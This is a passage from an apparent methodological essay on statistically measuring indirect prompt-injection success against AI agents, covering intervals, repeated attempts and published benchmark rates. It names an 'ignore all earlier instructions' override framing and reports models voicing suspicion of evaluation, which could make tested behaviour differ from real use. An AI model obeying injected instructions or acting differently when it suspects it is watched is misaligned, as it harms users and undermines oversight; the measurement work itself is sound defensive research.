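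The n used to calculate a rate's upper limit must be the number of runs that the rate covers. Rashidi gives an upper limit of 16.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 at every depth, which is correct for ASR. But at depth 1, Haiku called a tool in only 11 runs, so the upper limit for its conditional ASR is about 26%. For GPT-4o-mini at depth 4, which read the instruction in four runs, that limit is 49%. If the runs share tasks or wordings, n should also be adjusted to the effective sample size.

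To compare two rates, researchers need an interval for the difference between them. That interval can exclude zero, which indicates that the rates differ, even when the separate intervals overlap slightly.

Placement studies also tend to make many comparisons. Four framings have six possible pairs, and six independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 26% of the time. Four carriers with three positions each make 12 placements and 66 pairs. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With six tests, the runs needed per condition rise from 28 to 43 for the large gap and from 518 to about 800 for the small one. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives and detects at least as many real differences. Naming one or two main comparisons before the first run and treating the others as exploratory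 requires even fewer runs.

### When the model never complies

If a model never follows the injected instruction in a study's runs, the study can't detect a placement effect, but there may still be one. Suppose an agent obeys 0.02% of instructions at the front and 0.2% of those at the end. Despite this tenfold difference, about half of studies with 300 runs at each position would record no compliance at either.

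A result of zero successes still puts an upper limit on the true success rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no success in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n (the rule of three). After 0 successes in 300 runs, rates above about 1% are therefore unlikely. This limit applies only to the kinds of text and task in the study. Other texts may still succeed, as Guo and colleagues found when their trained attacker succeeded against GPT-5.4 where fixed texts never did.

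Zeros also cause problems in logistic models. If one condition has no successes, the best-fitting coefficient is infinite, and software may report a huge estimate with a huge standard error. One fix is to add half a success and half a failure to each condition. Rashidi did this to compare GPT-4o-mini with Haiku and got an odds ratio of about 60, with a confidence interval from 3.2 to 1,138. The direction of the difference is clear, but its size is almost unknown. If both conditions have zero successes, no correction can recover even the direction.

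When a model rarely complies, researchers can try to raise the compliance rate by using a harmless marker instruction or more effective injected text. If they switch to a weaker model instead, the results apply only to that model.

### Repeated attempts

A low rate per attempt can become a high one if an attacker keeps trying. With a 2% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is

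1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

The 64% figure assumes 50 independent attempts, each with a 2% chance of success. If the injection succeeds 20% of the time on one task in ten and never on the others, the average is still 2% per attempt, but 50 attempts on a randomly chosen task have only a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. The result also depends on whether the attacker repeats one wording or tries different ones. If one wording in 50 always works and the rest never do, repeating a randomly chosen wording 50 times has a 2% chance of success, while trying each wording once is certain to succeed.

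Published results can be used to check whether repeated attempts succeed independently of one another. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for Opus 4.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark. The technology news site VentureBeat reports results for Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes figures for two later models on Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injections. The last column of the table shows the rate we would expect, given the rate for one attempt, if attempts were independent.

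| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

Assuming that attempts are independent overstates the risk every time, and badly when there are many attempts. The Opus 4.5 figures almost exactly match a mixture in which each attempt succeeds 7.5% of the time in 63% of cases and never in the other 37%, which would give rates of 4.7%, 34% and 63%. Other mixtures could fit three numbers about as well, but cases clearly differ in difficulty.

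For a given average success rate per attempt, differences between cases always lower the chance of eventual success. An attacker who learns from failures raises that chance, because later attempts are better than earlier ones. The first effect seems to have outweighed the second in these results, but the opposite could happen in a system with a different attacker. It's therefore better to measure success after 50 attempts than to calculate it from the success rate for one.

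Counting success within several attempts gives higher rates but hardly reduces the number of runs needed to study placement on a resistant model. Telling 0.2% from 0.5% takes about 6,100 single attempts per condition. If each case gets up to 15 attempts, telling 2.0% from 5.5% takes 459 cases, or up to 6,900 runs.

### Mentions, consideration and failed attempts

When an agent never complies with injected instructions, researchers can still record what it did short of compliance. Failed attempts are the most useful of these outcomes because the agent has at least started to obey. In Guo and colleagues' tool-use tests, GPT-4o tried and failed to carry out 18.0% of the injections that it read but did not complete. For GPT-5.4 the figure was zero, so counting failed attempts would not have raised its measured rate.

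Mentions are more common than compliance but harder to interpret. An agent may mention an instruction because it is about to follow it or because it is warning the user. Ranking outcomes from "ignored" through "mentioned" to "carried out" would treat a warning as partial compliance. A placement that makes the instruction more conspicuous could then seem more dangerous even if it helps the agent recognise the attack. Studies therefore need to count mentions and refusals separately.

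If the model's reasoning is visible, researchers can also record whether the model considers the instruction. But a model can act on text that its reasoning never mentions, and developers often show only a summary of the reasoning. With an open-weight model, researchers could instead measure the probability that the model assigns to the first tokens of the injected tool call, which can vary with placement even if the agent never makes the call. A rise from one in a billion to one in ten million would be a real effect of placement, but it would have no practical importance unless placement also had an effect for injected instructions that agents sometimes follow.

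### How developers and outside testers measure robustness

Gray Swan's benchmark gives the most direct comparison of recent models, because it allows each the same number of attempts. Schneier quotes these rates of success within 15:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
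| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model roughly matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection evaluation in the card.

OpenAI reports success per attempt for attacks by GPT-Red, a model it trained through self-play and rewarded for finding successful attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the August update to the GPT-5.6 system card gives average indirect-injection success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, the three versions of the model. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time.

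The attack success rate against GPT-5.6 is therefore 0% to 0.6% with Guo and colleagues' fixed text, 3.77% per attempt with GPT-Red and 20.0% within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark (the last two figures are for Sol). None of these is the model's true vulnerability. A stronger attack also doesn't always have a higher measured success rate. Against Opus 5, Guo and colleagues' fixed text succeeded in 2.6% of workflow runs, compared with 0.2% for one attempt on Gray Swan's benchmark, though the tasks and goals differ. The workflow tasks may be a better starting point for a study of placement on a current model.

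Safeguards outside the model can change the results substantially. When Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, they lowered the rate of attack success within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and says that Anthropic claims the model is nearly immune in Anthropic's own software. If the scenarios were a random sample, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the attack success rate at 2.3% of scenarios. The software may partly explain the absence of successful attacks, so the result may not hold in another company's browser agent.

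VentureBeat notes that the Opus 4.6 card reports results by surface, number of attempts and safeguards. "Surface" means a setting such as coding or computer use, which is broader than a carrier. The tools, tasks and attacks differ between settings, as does the place of the instruction, so the gap between 0% and 17.8% isn't a placement effect. Labels in secondary reports can also be unreliable. VentureBeat describes the rise from 4.7% to 63% for Opus 4.5 as a result from coding environments, while The Decoder presents it as a general benchmark. Under VentureBeat's label, coding results appear to improve dramatically between Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but the difference might only reflect a change of test.

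None of these developer figures is broken down by whether the injection appeared at the start or the end, in a README or a source comment, or as a setup step or a plain request. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer because it reports attack success in a competition by strategy, though the texts weren't matched across strategies. The paper isn't fully independent of the developers, because staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote it with staff from Gray Swan and US and UK government institutes.

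Low rates in any of these tests may also depend on whether the model notices that it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Such suspicion could also distort comparisons between framings. A crude order to ignore all earlier instructions looks more like a test than a plausible setup step does, so part of the difference in compliance between them might disappear in real use. Researchers should count how often the agent voices suspicion under each framing. They shouldn't simply drop those runs, because the framing may have caused the suspicion, and the remaining runs would no longer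 be comparable across framings.
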